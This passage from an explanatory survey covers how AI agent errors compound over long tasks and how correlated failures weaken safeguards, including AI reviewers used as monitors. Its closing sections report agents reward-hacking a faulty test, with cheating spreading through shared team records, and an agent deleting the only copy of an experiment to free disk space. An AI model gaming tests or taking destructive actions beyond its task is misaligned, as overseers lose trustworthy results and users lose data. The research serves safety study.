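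Those last two figures cover nine worlds. Only 11 of the 13 worlds had 20 subtasks, and the researchers left out two of these because all 19 models failed the full chain on every attempt. In both, the grader checked intermediate steps that the chain's short instruction did not mention. A reference solution passes both chains, so they are solvable, but the researchers do not determine whether the instructions or the models caused the failures. Including the two worlds lowers the observed rate to 60.9%. That is still above the predicted rate across all 11, which would be only 52% even if the models had passed every subtask in those two worlds when working on it alone.

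The average comes from only nine worlds, though, and two of them were much harder than the rest. In those two, the models passed 4.2% and 17.9% of their attempts at the full chain. The published counts imply that they passed 92.5% in the other seven. Replacing an easy world with another hard one would have lowered the average by about nine points.

Small errors accumulating over 20 subtasks would not produce this split. In 169 of the 219 failed runs, the agent left the service in the correct state but submitted a wrong or incomplete final answer. All but two of those runs came from the two hard worlds, so most of the failures were wrong or incomplete final answers in just two chains.

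### What the chains leave out

The researchers offer two explanations for the surplus. One is that the grader checks less in a chain than in the separate subtasks. It checks the answer and the result of the last subtask, plus any earlier result the chain depends on, but few subtasks depend on one another. The instruction also describes only one overall goal. Successful runs on the nine full chains took a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask, so the agents can hardly have completed all 20 subtasks separately.

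The other explanation is that an agent that succeeds at the early subtasks in a world tends to succeed at the later ones in the same run. This positive correlation would make flawless runs more common.

The difference in grading could account for the whole gap. If agents passed each of 20 subtasks 95.7% of the time, the product would be 41.4%. If only seven subtasks counted, the predicted success rate would be 73%, almost the same as the observed rate. If only the last one counted, the prediction would be well over 90%, and the agents would have done worse than predicted. Competence may carry over, but this result doesn't establish that it does. Checking all 20 subtasks inside each chain would distinguish the two explanations.

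The test does show that multiplying subtask success rates can badly underestimate how often agents reach the goal of a workflow when they can skip some of the listed steps. In that case the estimate is too low because N, the number of steps, is too high, and the errors may well be independent.

### Long tasks that are not chains of short ones

*Beyond pass@1* reports the opposite, that agents do worse on long tasks than the formula predicts. It tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks are grouped by how long a person would need: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to two hours) and very long (more than two hours).

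The paper treats a medium task as two short tasks and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so if success rates multiplied, it would have completed 0.758⁴ = 33.0% of the long ones, but it completed 22.2%. Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of the short tasks, which predicts 28.6% of the medium ones, but it completed 12.1%.

These two examples are not typical of the paper's data, since eight of its ten models did better on long tasks than the same calculation predicts. Mistral Small 3.2, for instance, completed 62.6%, while the formula predicts 29.5%. On medium tasks, four models did better than predicted and six did worse. Average success also rose slightly from the long tasks to the very long ones, from 50.5% to 52.1%, which could not happen if longer tasks simply contained more of the same risky steps.

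The exponent of four is also doubtful. A short task takes a person at most five minutes and a long one at least 30, so long tasks take at least six times as long. With an exponent of six, the prediction for Qwen3 30B falls to 19%, and all ten models do better on long tasks than predicted. Counting the agent's actions instead of human time gives a different exponent for each kind of work. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25.

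The long tasks are not chains of the short ones. A short software task might be to fix a bug in one function, and a long one to add a login system across many parts of an application. Nobody measured how often the models could complete the parts of a long task separately. The drop in scores also depended on the kind of work. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The test software also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, a limit that long tasks are more likely to reach.

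The paper attributes the shortfall to positively correlated errors and supports this with the faulty derivation discussed earlier. But its comparison cannot show whether errors are correlated, because the paper never measures the parts of the tasks whose success it predicts.

### Parts get harder when combined

In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test, which combined questions without changing them. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put three to 20 of them in a single prompt. They scored each question separately, so accuracy could not fall merely because there were more chances to make a mistake.

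Accuracy fell on six of the eight sets of questions. The other two sets required little reasoning, and combining their questions helped most models. Claude Opus 5 was tested only on a set of graduate-level science questions, and its accuracy per question fell by about seven percentage points when ten shared a prompt. If errors were independent, a drop of that size from near-perfect accuracy would reduce the chance of getting all ten right to about one in two. The drop was only 0.9 points when the researchers combined six questions at a time from the whole set, including questions that the model sometimes got wrong alone.

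Li and colleagues attribute the loss to models reasoning less about each question. Among the open models, the amount of reasoning per question typically shrank in proportion to k^(−0.54), where k is the number of questions in the prompt. At that rate, each of ten questions gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Accuracy fell most on questions that needed long reasoning. When the researchers gave models one question at a time and cut off their reasoning at the length it had reached in a combined prompt, accuracy fell even further, again mostly on these questions. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available context, so running out of space was not the cause.

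This resembles Zhao's finding that models made more errors on the same arithmetic steps when those steps were part of a longer task. Both studies used single prompts. An agent can reason again before every action, so it may not ration its reasoning in the same way.

Two other tests show how much the result varies. *R-HORIZON* (2025) links competition mathematics problems so that each needs a number computed from the previous answer, and a model passes only if every answer is right. *CodeWalk* (2026) describes a multi-stage program, and the model must work out how its total running time grows with input size. The table compares some of their results with the product of the average success rates on single problems or stages.

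| Test | Model | Parts | Product | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R-HORIZON*, 2024 contest | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 5 | 72% | 69% |
| *R-HORIZON*, 2025 contest | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 5 | 67% | 29% |
| *R-HORIZON*, 2025 contest | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 51% | 25% |
| *CodeWalk* | GPT-5.6-Sol | 10 | 2% | 35% |
| *CodeWalk* | Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 29% | 4% |

Cascading errors cannot explain the shortfalls in the mathematics test, because a single wrong answer fails the whole chain, whether or not more follow. The models must have been less likely to solve a problem even when all their earlier answers were right. DeepSeek-R1 did as well on five-problem chains as it would have if the problems were independent and its success rate on each had fallen from 87% to 76%. Models also often stopped before answering all the problems.

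In the programming test, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded far more often than the product of its success rates on individual stages would predict. It had to give only one answer, and misjudging one stage may not change that answer if another stage takes up most of the running time. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B succeeded far less often than the product of its own rates would predict, because it ran out of time. It had enough time for one stage, but almost all its failures on two or more stages were timeouts.

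### A million steps without an error

If parts get harder when they share a prompt, one remedy is to give each part its own prompt. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Their system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that is not a dedicated reasoning model, though it wrote out its reasoning for each move before answering.

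Each move was a separate request to the model. The prompt contained the rules, a procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It did not include a history of the model's mistakes, and it did not grow as the task went on. The moves were also about equally hard, and the error rate per move stayed about the same when the researchers added disks. Two assumptions of the independent-step model, a constant error rate and independence between steps, were therefore nearly true by design.

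The system also could not correct a wrong move, so the error rate had to be extremely low. If the model got one move in 1,000 wrong, its chance of completing the puzzle would be less than one in 10^455.

Voting reduced the error rate. For each move, the system kept asking the model until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, and that all wrong votes are for the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and this sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely. Therefore

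P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle. For 20 disks, the results are:

| Error rate per vote | k = 1 (no voting) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

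Meyerson and colleagues used a required lead of k = 3. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At a 1% error rate, raising k by one lets a task be 99 times as long with the same reliability.

### When votes share a mistake

The voting formula assumes that votes on the same step are independent, and voting helps only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of giving the right answer at some step and otherwise always makes the same mistake. The right answer then wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and 2% with k = 10, so more voting makes failure more likely.

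Meyerson and colleagues first looked for shared mistakes by running the model twice on 10,000 random moves. It got no move wrong both times. This rules out the model nearly always failing on the same moves, but it is weak evidence against rarer shared mistakes, because with an error rate of about one in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors.

The full puzzle was a better test. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. The researchers found many more such moves when they counted every answer, including very long and badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers barely changed the average error rate, but it removed some of the shared mistakes.

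Even so, one move needed 18 votes before the right answer won. In the wrong answers the researchers published for this move, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a puzzle on which the same voting method fails. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of pieces on a line have to swap places by sliding and jumping. When each move was a separate request and an answer needed a three-vote lead to be accepted, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of attempts with 11 pieces in each block (143 moves), but in only 16% with 12 pieces (168 moves). Its error rate was close to zero on most moves and above 50% on a few. On those moves it tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so more votes did not help.

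Requiring the model to work out several moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed raised the success rate with 12 pieces to 56%. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that this lets the model notice when a wrong move leads to a contradiction. Isolating each step, which had protected the model from its earlier mistakes, had also removed the context that could reveal new ones.

Few tasks people give agents are as convenient as the Towers of Hanoi, where the researchers supplied the strategy, every step had the same form, and the system could check whether two answers agreed by comparing them exactly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many important tasks can be divided into steps this small.

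### What decides the sign of the gap

These tests predict a chain's success rate from how often each part succeeds alone. When a chain requires every part to succeed, it does better than predicted if, overall, parts succeed more often after all earlier parts have succeeded than they do alone, and worse if they succeed less often.

Clustered errors raise the success rates of subtasks within a chain, while longer inputs, less reasoning per subtask and shared time limits lower them. These effects can cancel out, so even if a chain's success rate matches the predicted rate, its errors may not be independent.

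If a task can succeed with some parts skipped or some mistakes repaired, its success rate can exceed the product of its subtasks' success rates, even when errors are independent. This doesn't apply when every part matters. Agents often reach the end of a 20-part workflow without doing all of it, but that doesn't help an agent that has to send 20 payments to the right accounts. The relevant figure for that task is the error rate on each payment, measured while the agent is handling all 20.

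## Do backups, repeated runs and AI reviewers fail together?

Backups, repeated runs and AI reviewers often fail on the same cases, because some cases are hard for all of them. A second safeguard usually still helps, but much less than you would expect from multiplying the failure rates. In the best-known experiment on the subject, pairs of separately written programs failed together about 36 times as often as they would have if they had failed independently.

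Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of an agent's harmful actions, and an action does damage only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, both safeguards miss 1% × 1% of harmful actions, or one in 10,000. A third independent safeguard with the same miss rate would reduce this to one in a million. Multiplying in this way makes several mediocre checks look better than one excellent check, but it understates the risk if the safeguards tend to miss the same actions. When errors cluster, more runs of a long task are error-free, but backups are less useful, because a backup matters only when the first safeguard has already failed.

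### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers have long used duplicate hardware to protect against parts that wear out. But copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so a software backup has to be a different program. In N-version programming, several people write programs from the same specification without consulting one another. The programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority answer.

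Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million new random inputs and compared their answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

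The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. The published test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

Their published counts also show how much a backup would have helped. The table gives averages over all possible pairs and trios of the 27 programs.

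| Event | Observed, per million inputs | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 702 | 702 |
| At least two of three programs fail | 37 | 1.1 |
| Both programs in a pair fail | 13 | 0.36 |

If either program in a pair could prevent an accident, adding the second program would have made accidents 54 times rarer. That is a large gain, but the product rule predicts they would be almost 2,000 times rarer.

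One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have shared none. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed all involved programs from both universities, so having programmers at two universities did not prevent shared faults.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. In one case, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and some students tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake. Another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too.

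However, none of the inputs tested caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right every time.

### The dispute over the experiment

Knight and Leveson concluded only that these programs did not fail independently. They warned that the result might not apply to other problems, and said N-version programming might still work with more versions. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees.

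The experiment still attracted years of criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and his former students. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written around 1990, quotes the objections and answers them. It is one side's account, but it gives enough data to judge some of the arguments.

The critics argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual programming process and a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They cited a UCLA study in which six programs rarely contained identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence. In their own experiment, some programs had failed on the same inputs because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. The UCLA researchers had not published an analysis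 of whether their programs failed together, which is what matters for a backup.

The best evidence against the critics is a replication by a team led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, John Kelly. The team collected 20 programs from four universities, written with a method close to UCLA's, and ran them on 921,000 inputs. They also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The average program failed on 0.6% of inputs, while a majority vote of three programs failed on 0.02%. Voting again helped a lot despite the dependence, making failures about 30 times rarer.

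The critics had a better argument about the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed if most programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. One critic, Mark Joseph, argued that the system would produce a wrong result only if the wrong answers were similar, because different answers would reveal the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed.

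The better definition depends on whether the system can stop safely. Knight and Leveson's paper describes two systems that could. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps. If they kept disagreeing, the system disconnected and the aircraft had to be landed using backup procedures. Swedish railways turned signals red when their two programs disagreed. An agent about to delete a database can usually wait for a person too, so a disagreement between two checks is useful even if nobody yet knows which is right. The danger is that both checks wrongly approve the deletion.

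### Why separate work produces shared failures

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. The explanation requires only that some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. If two people write programs separately, then on that particular input the programs fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

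P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product rule's prediction, and the second is the variance in difficulty between inputs. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, so programs written by programmers from the same pool fail together at least as often as the product rule predicts.

The effect can be very large. Suppose two safeguards always catch 98% of harmful actions, and each has a separate 50% chance of missing any of the other 2%. Each safeguard then misses 1% of harmful actions overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1% × 1% = 0.01% of harmful actions. In fact both miss 2% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5%, which is fifty times as many. Once one safeguard has missed an action, the chance that the other misses it too is 50% rather than 1%.

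The next table shows four ways for safeguards to have the same average miss rate of 1%.

| Where the misses occur | Two safeguards both miss | Three safeguards all miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, with a 1% chance | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10% of cases, with a 10% chance | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 2% of cases, with a 50% chance | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 1% of cases, every time | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, the safeguards all miss the same cases, so adding more of them does not help. Testing each safeguard alone would not reveal which row applies, because the individual miss rate is 1% in all four rows.

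As in the puzzle experiments described earlier, voting makes matters worse on cases that each reviewer is more likely to get wrong than right.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula also describes Knight and Leveson's data. Pairs of programs failed together on 13 inputs per million, but the product rule, which assumes independent failures, accounts for only about 0.4 of these. The rest, about 97%, came from differences in difficulty between inputs.

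### One shared failure in ten

Reliability engineers often use a simpler calculation that doesn't require knowing why failures coincide. The nuclear industry led the work on common-cause failures, which can defeat the redundancy that a reactor's safety depends on, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's teaching slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*.

The beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of two safeguards fails with probability p, then

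P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, both fail together 0.1% + (0.9%)² ≈ 0.11% of the time. That is about eleven times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. Nearly all of the 0.11% comes from the shared failures, so a third safeguard with the same shared cause would barely help, and no number of them could bring the rate below 0.1%.

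Even a small β matters when failures are rare. At p = 1%, if two safeguards share just 1% of their failures, the chance that both fail is double what it would be under independence. Shared failures outnumber coincidental ones once β exceeds about p. Knight and Leveson's programs correspond to a β of only about 2%, but each failed so rarely that joint failures were 36 times as common as expected under independence. For the same β, assuming independence therefore underestimates joint failures by a larger factor when the safeguards are more reliable.

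The beta-factor model fits a software provider's outage better than it fits hard cases. The content-filter crashes in the Who&When collection, for example, all had the same cause, which had little to do with the other agents' ability. People can easily overlook such causes when they examine failures one at a time. Wang and colleagues found that in 21 of the affected runs, the collection's human annotators blamed an agent other than the one that crashed.

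### A scale for dependence between human steps

Human operators can also make one mistake after another, or fail to catch each other's mistakes. Nuclear safety analysts have a standard way to estimate this, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that its five levels of dependence are all cases of one formula:

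P(second error, given a first) = a + (1 − a)k

Here k is the chance of the second error if the steps were independent, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| Level of dependence | a | Chance of a second error if k = 1% | Chance of a second error if k = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Low | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Moderate | 14% | 15% | 17% |
| High | 50% | 51% | 52% |
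| Complete | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In one example from the THERP handbook, a technician calibrates three instruments. If the technician had an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But suppose the technician sets up the test equipment incorrectly 1% of the time, which makes all three calibrations wrong unless the technician notices. The handbook's analysts judged that nine times in ten, the technician would become suspicious on finding that a second instrument also seemed to need adjusting. All three would then be wrong 1% × 10% = 0.1% of the time, a thousand times as often as if the errors were independent.

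Agents' errors would score fairly high on this scale. Rahman and colleagues measured error rates for software agents of 3.0% after a right step and 40.4% after a wrong one. Taking the first rate as k gives a degree of dependence of 39%, between moderate and high. Their rates for terminal agents give 56%, slightly above high. The comparison is rough, because an agent's step may be much smaller than an operator's task, and some of the apparent dependence comes from some tasks being harder than others.

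The human scale is partly guesswork. Yang and Park report that nobody documented a technical basis for THERP's values, although analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. When Yang and Park estimated the dependence between eight pairs of actions that student operators performed on a nuclear plant simulator, the values ranged from about 20% to 100%.

These estimates are probably too high. For each pair, both actions failed in only one or two of 12 to 16 trials, and the list includes only pairs that failed together at least once. Yang and Park also set k, the error rate without dependence, to 0.1% because they could not measure it, although students often failed some of these actions. One pair's estimated dependence is 53%, but it would be about 30% if k were 33%, the rate at which students failed the second action overall.

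### Repeated runs of the same agent

An AI agent's repeated runs on the same task also tend to succeed or fail together. In METR's time-horizon data, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that this would happen only about 60% of the time if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the agent and how long the task takes humans.

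An agent's runs can agree far more often than task length alone predicts even if no run influenced another, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The runs can still be independent on any one task, just as Eckhardt and Lee's programs are on any one input.

GPT-5's six runs, for example, either all succeeded or all failed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its 50% time horizon. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of success, all six would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks.

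A retry is therefore a weak backup. In Zhao's model of METR's data, with parameters close to the estimates for leading agents, an agent that fails a task at its 50% horizon has only about a 14% chance of succeeding on a second run. If the runs were independent, the chance would be 50%. The coding agents discussed earlier also gained much less from fresh retries than they would have if their errors were independent.

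Agreement between runs is an advantage when every run has to succeed. A preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, estimated the task length at which an agent succeeds on all four of four runs half the time. This length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If an agent had the same chance of success on all tasks of a given length, it would have to succeed on 84% of single runs to succeed on all four half the time. On curves like METR's, that would make the length five to eight times shorter than the 50% horizon.

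Agreement between runs is therefore also weak evidence that an answer is right. When all runs of a task have the same result, that result is sometimes failure. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson criticized a similar practice, in which engineers tested pairs of programs on many inputs and assumed that an output was correct if both programs agreed. Such a test cannot detect a fault that makes both programs give the same wrong output.

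Nguyen and Fithian's more detailed model accounts for both how hard a task is for agents in general and whether a particular agent does unusually well or badly on it. This distinction matters when choosing a backup, because switching to another AI model can help if the task is unusually hard for the first one, but does little if the task is hard for all of them.

### When the reviewer is also an AI

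An AI reviewer is a backup for the agent whose work it checks. A mistake gets through if the agent makes it and the reviewer misses it. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describe a version of Eckhardt and Lee's formula for two programs written by different methods, and it applies here too. If A(x) is the chance that the agent makes a mistake on task x, and R(x) is the chance that the reviewer would miss it, then

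P(mistake gets through) = average of A × average of R + covariance of A and R

The covariance is positive if the reviewer is weakest on the tasks where the agent makes the most mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake on 2% of tasks, and a reviewer misses 5% of the mistakes its developers planted in ordinary tasks. The product rule gives 0.1% of tasks ending with an undetected mistake. But suppose the agent's real mistakes mostly come from misreading ambiguous instructions, and the reviewer misreads them in the same way half the time. Then about 1% of tasks end with an undetected mistake, roughly ten times as many. A reviewer's miss rate on planted mistakes is therefore a poor guide to its miss rate on the agent's own mistakes unless the two kinds are similar.

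Adding a second AI reviewer raises the same problem. In tests by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-5.5 missed 18% of flawed software engineering runs and Claude Opus 4.6 missed 68%. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss 12%. But with the same individual rates, the pair could miss anywhere from none of the flawed runs to 18%. At 18%, Claude Opus 4.6 would miss every run that GPT-5.5 missed, so adding it would catch no more flawed runs. A second reviewer also adds false alarms.

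Using a different model does not always make errors independent. In Li's two-stage security task, for example, errors were correlated because some inputs were hard at both stages. The experiment tested successive stages of one task, not an agent and its reviewer, but the same could happen when a reviewer has to solve the same hard problem as the agent.

Several agents in one team can also overlook the same evidence. Wang and colleagues studied failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the agents rarely acted on evidence of an error. Putting several agents on a task therefore does not guarantee an independent check.

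### What diversity buys

The strongest reason to use different methods is that their weaknesses may not overlap. Popov and Littlewood explain that if different cases are difficult for each method, the covariance can be negative, and two safeguards can then do better than the product rule predicts. Suppose one safeguard fails only within a certain 2% of harmful actions, another fails only within a different 2%, and each misses half of the actions in its 2%. Each misses 1% of harmful actions overall, but no harmful action gets past both.

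Combining two methods is a fairly safe choice even if they share some weaknesses. Popov and Littlewood report that combining two equally good methods is, at worst, as good on average as using one method twice, which is Eckhardt and Lee's result.

The THERP handbook gives the example of a person checking a tax return. Someone who adds up the same column of figures in the same order is likely to repeat a mistake, so the handbook assigns high dependence between the original work and the check. If they add the column in the opposite direction, the dependence is low. Waiting a day makes arithmetic mistakes essentially independent, but the person may still misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

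The same reasoning suggests giving AI reviewers different evidence, not just different names or prompts. For example, a reviewer that reads an agent's report and a test that inspects the database have less in common than two reviewers that read the report. Wang and colleagues reached a similar view from their failed runs. They judged that three controls could have caught most of the errors: independent judges reading the evidence that the agents had ignored, fixed statements of what the task required, and fresh checks of the agents' beliefs against the environment. They did not rerun the tasks with these controls, so they did not measure how many errors the controls would have caught.

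Language models have also made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, notes that N-version programming was long used mainly in safety-critical work because N versions cost about N times as much as one. People have now begun experimenting with many versions again. But if one model writes all the versions from the same prompt, they come from a single pool, as in Eckhardt and Lee's analysis, and differences in difficulty between inputs will make them fail together. A mistake in the specification will affect every version, whichever models write them.

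Improving safeguards can also make them more alike. Popov and Littlewood point out that engineers who test two programs against each other, and fix faults whenever the outputs differ, make the programs more reliable but less diverse. The remaining faults are increasingly ones that both programs share. Developers could cause the same problem by retraining two AI reviewers on the cases where they disagree, since those cases don't include the mistakes that both miss.

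### Measuring the overlap

Proving that two safeguards are independent is much harder than discovering that they are not. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Even when the required rate is less extreme, testing is difficult. To be 95% confident that two safeguards jointly miss no more than 0.01% of harmful actions, a developer would need to test them on about 30,000 harmful actions with no joint misses.

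Strong dependence is much easier to detect. A developer can collect 100 harmful actions that the first safeguard missed and give them to the second. If the second safeguard misses 1% of actions overall and its misses are independent of the first's, it should miss about one of the 100. In the earlier example, where all the misses fell on 2% of cases, it would miss about 50. This test measures how well the second safeguard does its job as a backup, which is to catch what the first one missed.

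## Are harmful actions scattered slips, or do they share a cause?

Some of agents' harmful actions are scattered slips, but most of the serious cases that developers documented in 2026 had a shared cause, such as a habit from training or a fault in a test's setup. The main evidence for scattered slips is about wrong answers, not harmful actions.

An agent's failure rate is a poor guide to how often it does harm. An agent can fail a task without doing harm, for example by stopping and reporting that the task is impossible. It can also succeed and do serious harm, and sometimes it succeeds because of the harmful action. One agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment.

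### Accidents without a goal

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. They gave models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. If a model always picks the same wrong option, its error is all bias. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

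This share has a simple meaning when a run can only go right or wrong. If a run of task i goes wrong with probability q_i, and the error is squared, then bias² is q_i², variance is q_i(1 − q_i), and the two add up to q_i. Summing over tasks gives

error-incoherence = Σ q_i(1 − q_i) / Σ q_i

This is the chance that a second run of the same task goes right, given that the first went wrong.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software issues and questions about AI safety. Variance made up more of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were more incoherent but about as accurate. Software runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

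Larger models were more coherent on some tasks but not others. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, errors on easy questions became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest questions, errors stayed as inconsistent or became more so, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

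Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change bias. An agent acting in the real world usually cannot average over attempts, because it cannot reset the world between them. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a misaligned goal.

### Random outcomes can have a shared cause

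Error-incoherence cannot establish that harmful actions have separate causes. If a single trained habit leads an agent to do harm in 1% of runs on every task, its error-incoherence is 99%. If the same habit leads to harm in 80% of runs, its error-incoherence is 20%. A rare failure can therefore look random whatever its cause. But rarity alone does not explain the researchers' results, because on easy questions larger models made fewer errors and the remaining errors were more consistent.

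Consistent errors don't necessarily mean that an agent has the wrong goal, either. In Zhao's model of METR's data, retries succeed so rarely that about 86% of the error on tasks at an agent's 50% horizon is bias by this measure. The most likely reason is that the agent cannot do some of those tasks.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training objectives matched what developers intended. They expect bias to dominate as models improve where training rewards the wrong thing. They therefore think their results make it relatively more important to study badly specified goals and reward hacking, in which a model earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

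### Cheating spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on whether agents learn reward hacking from one another. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code tailored to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could pass that test only by cheating, which meant writing code that gave the expected wrong answer. Honest agents failed the test or reported it.

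GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison alone does not prove that the cheats spread, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat may also tempt its teammates. In later experiments, Vaid planted cheats in the record and changed one feature at a time. Adding a single accepted cheat had these effects:

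| Model | Cheated with no cheat in the record | Cheated with one accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the cheats. It reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. But agents could also learn from the code how to pass a test that code that didn't cheat always failed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

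Agents can also share a cause without seeing one another's work. In the first round, when the team record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 runs, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. A developer who put that sentence in every agent's instructions could cause many agents to cheat at once, even if none of them saw another's work.

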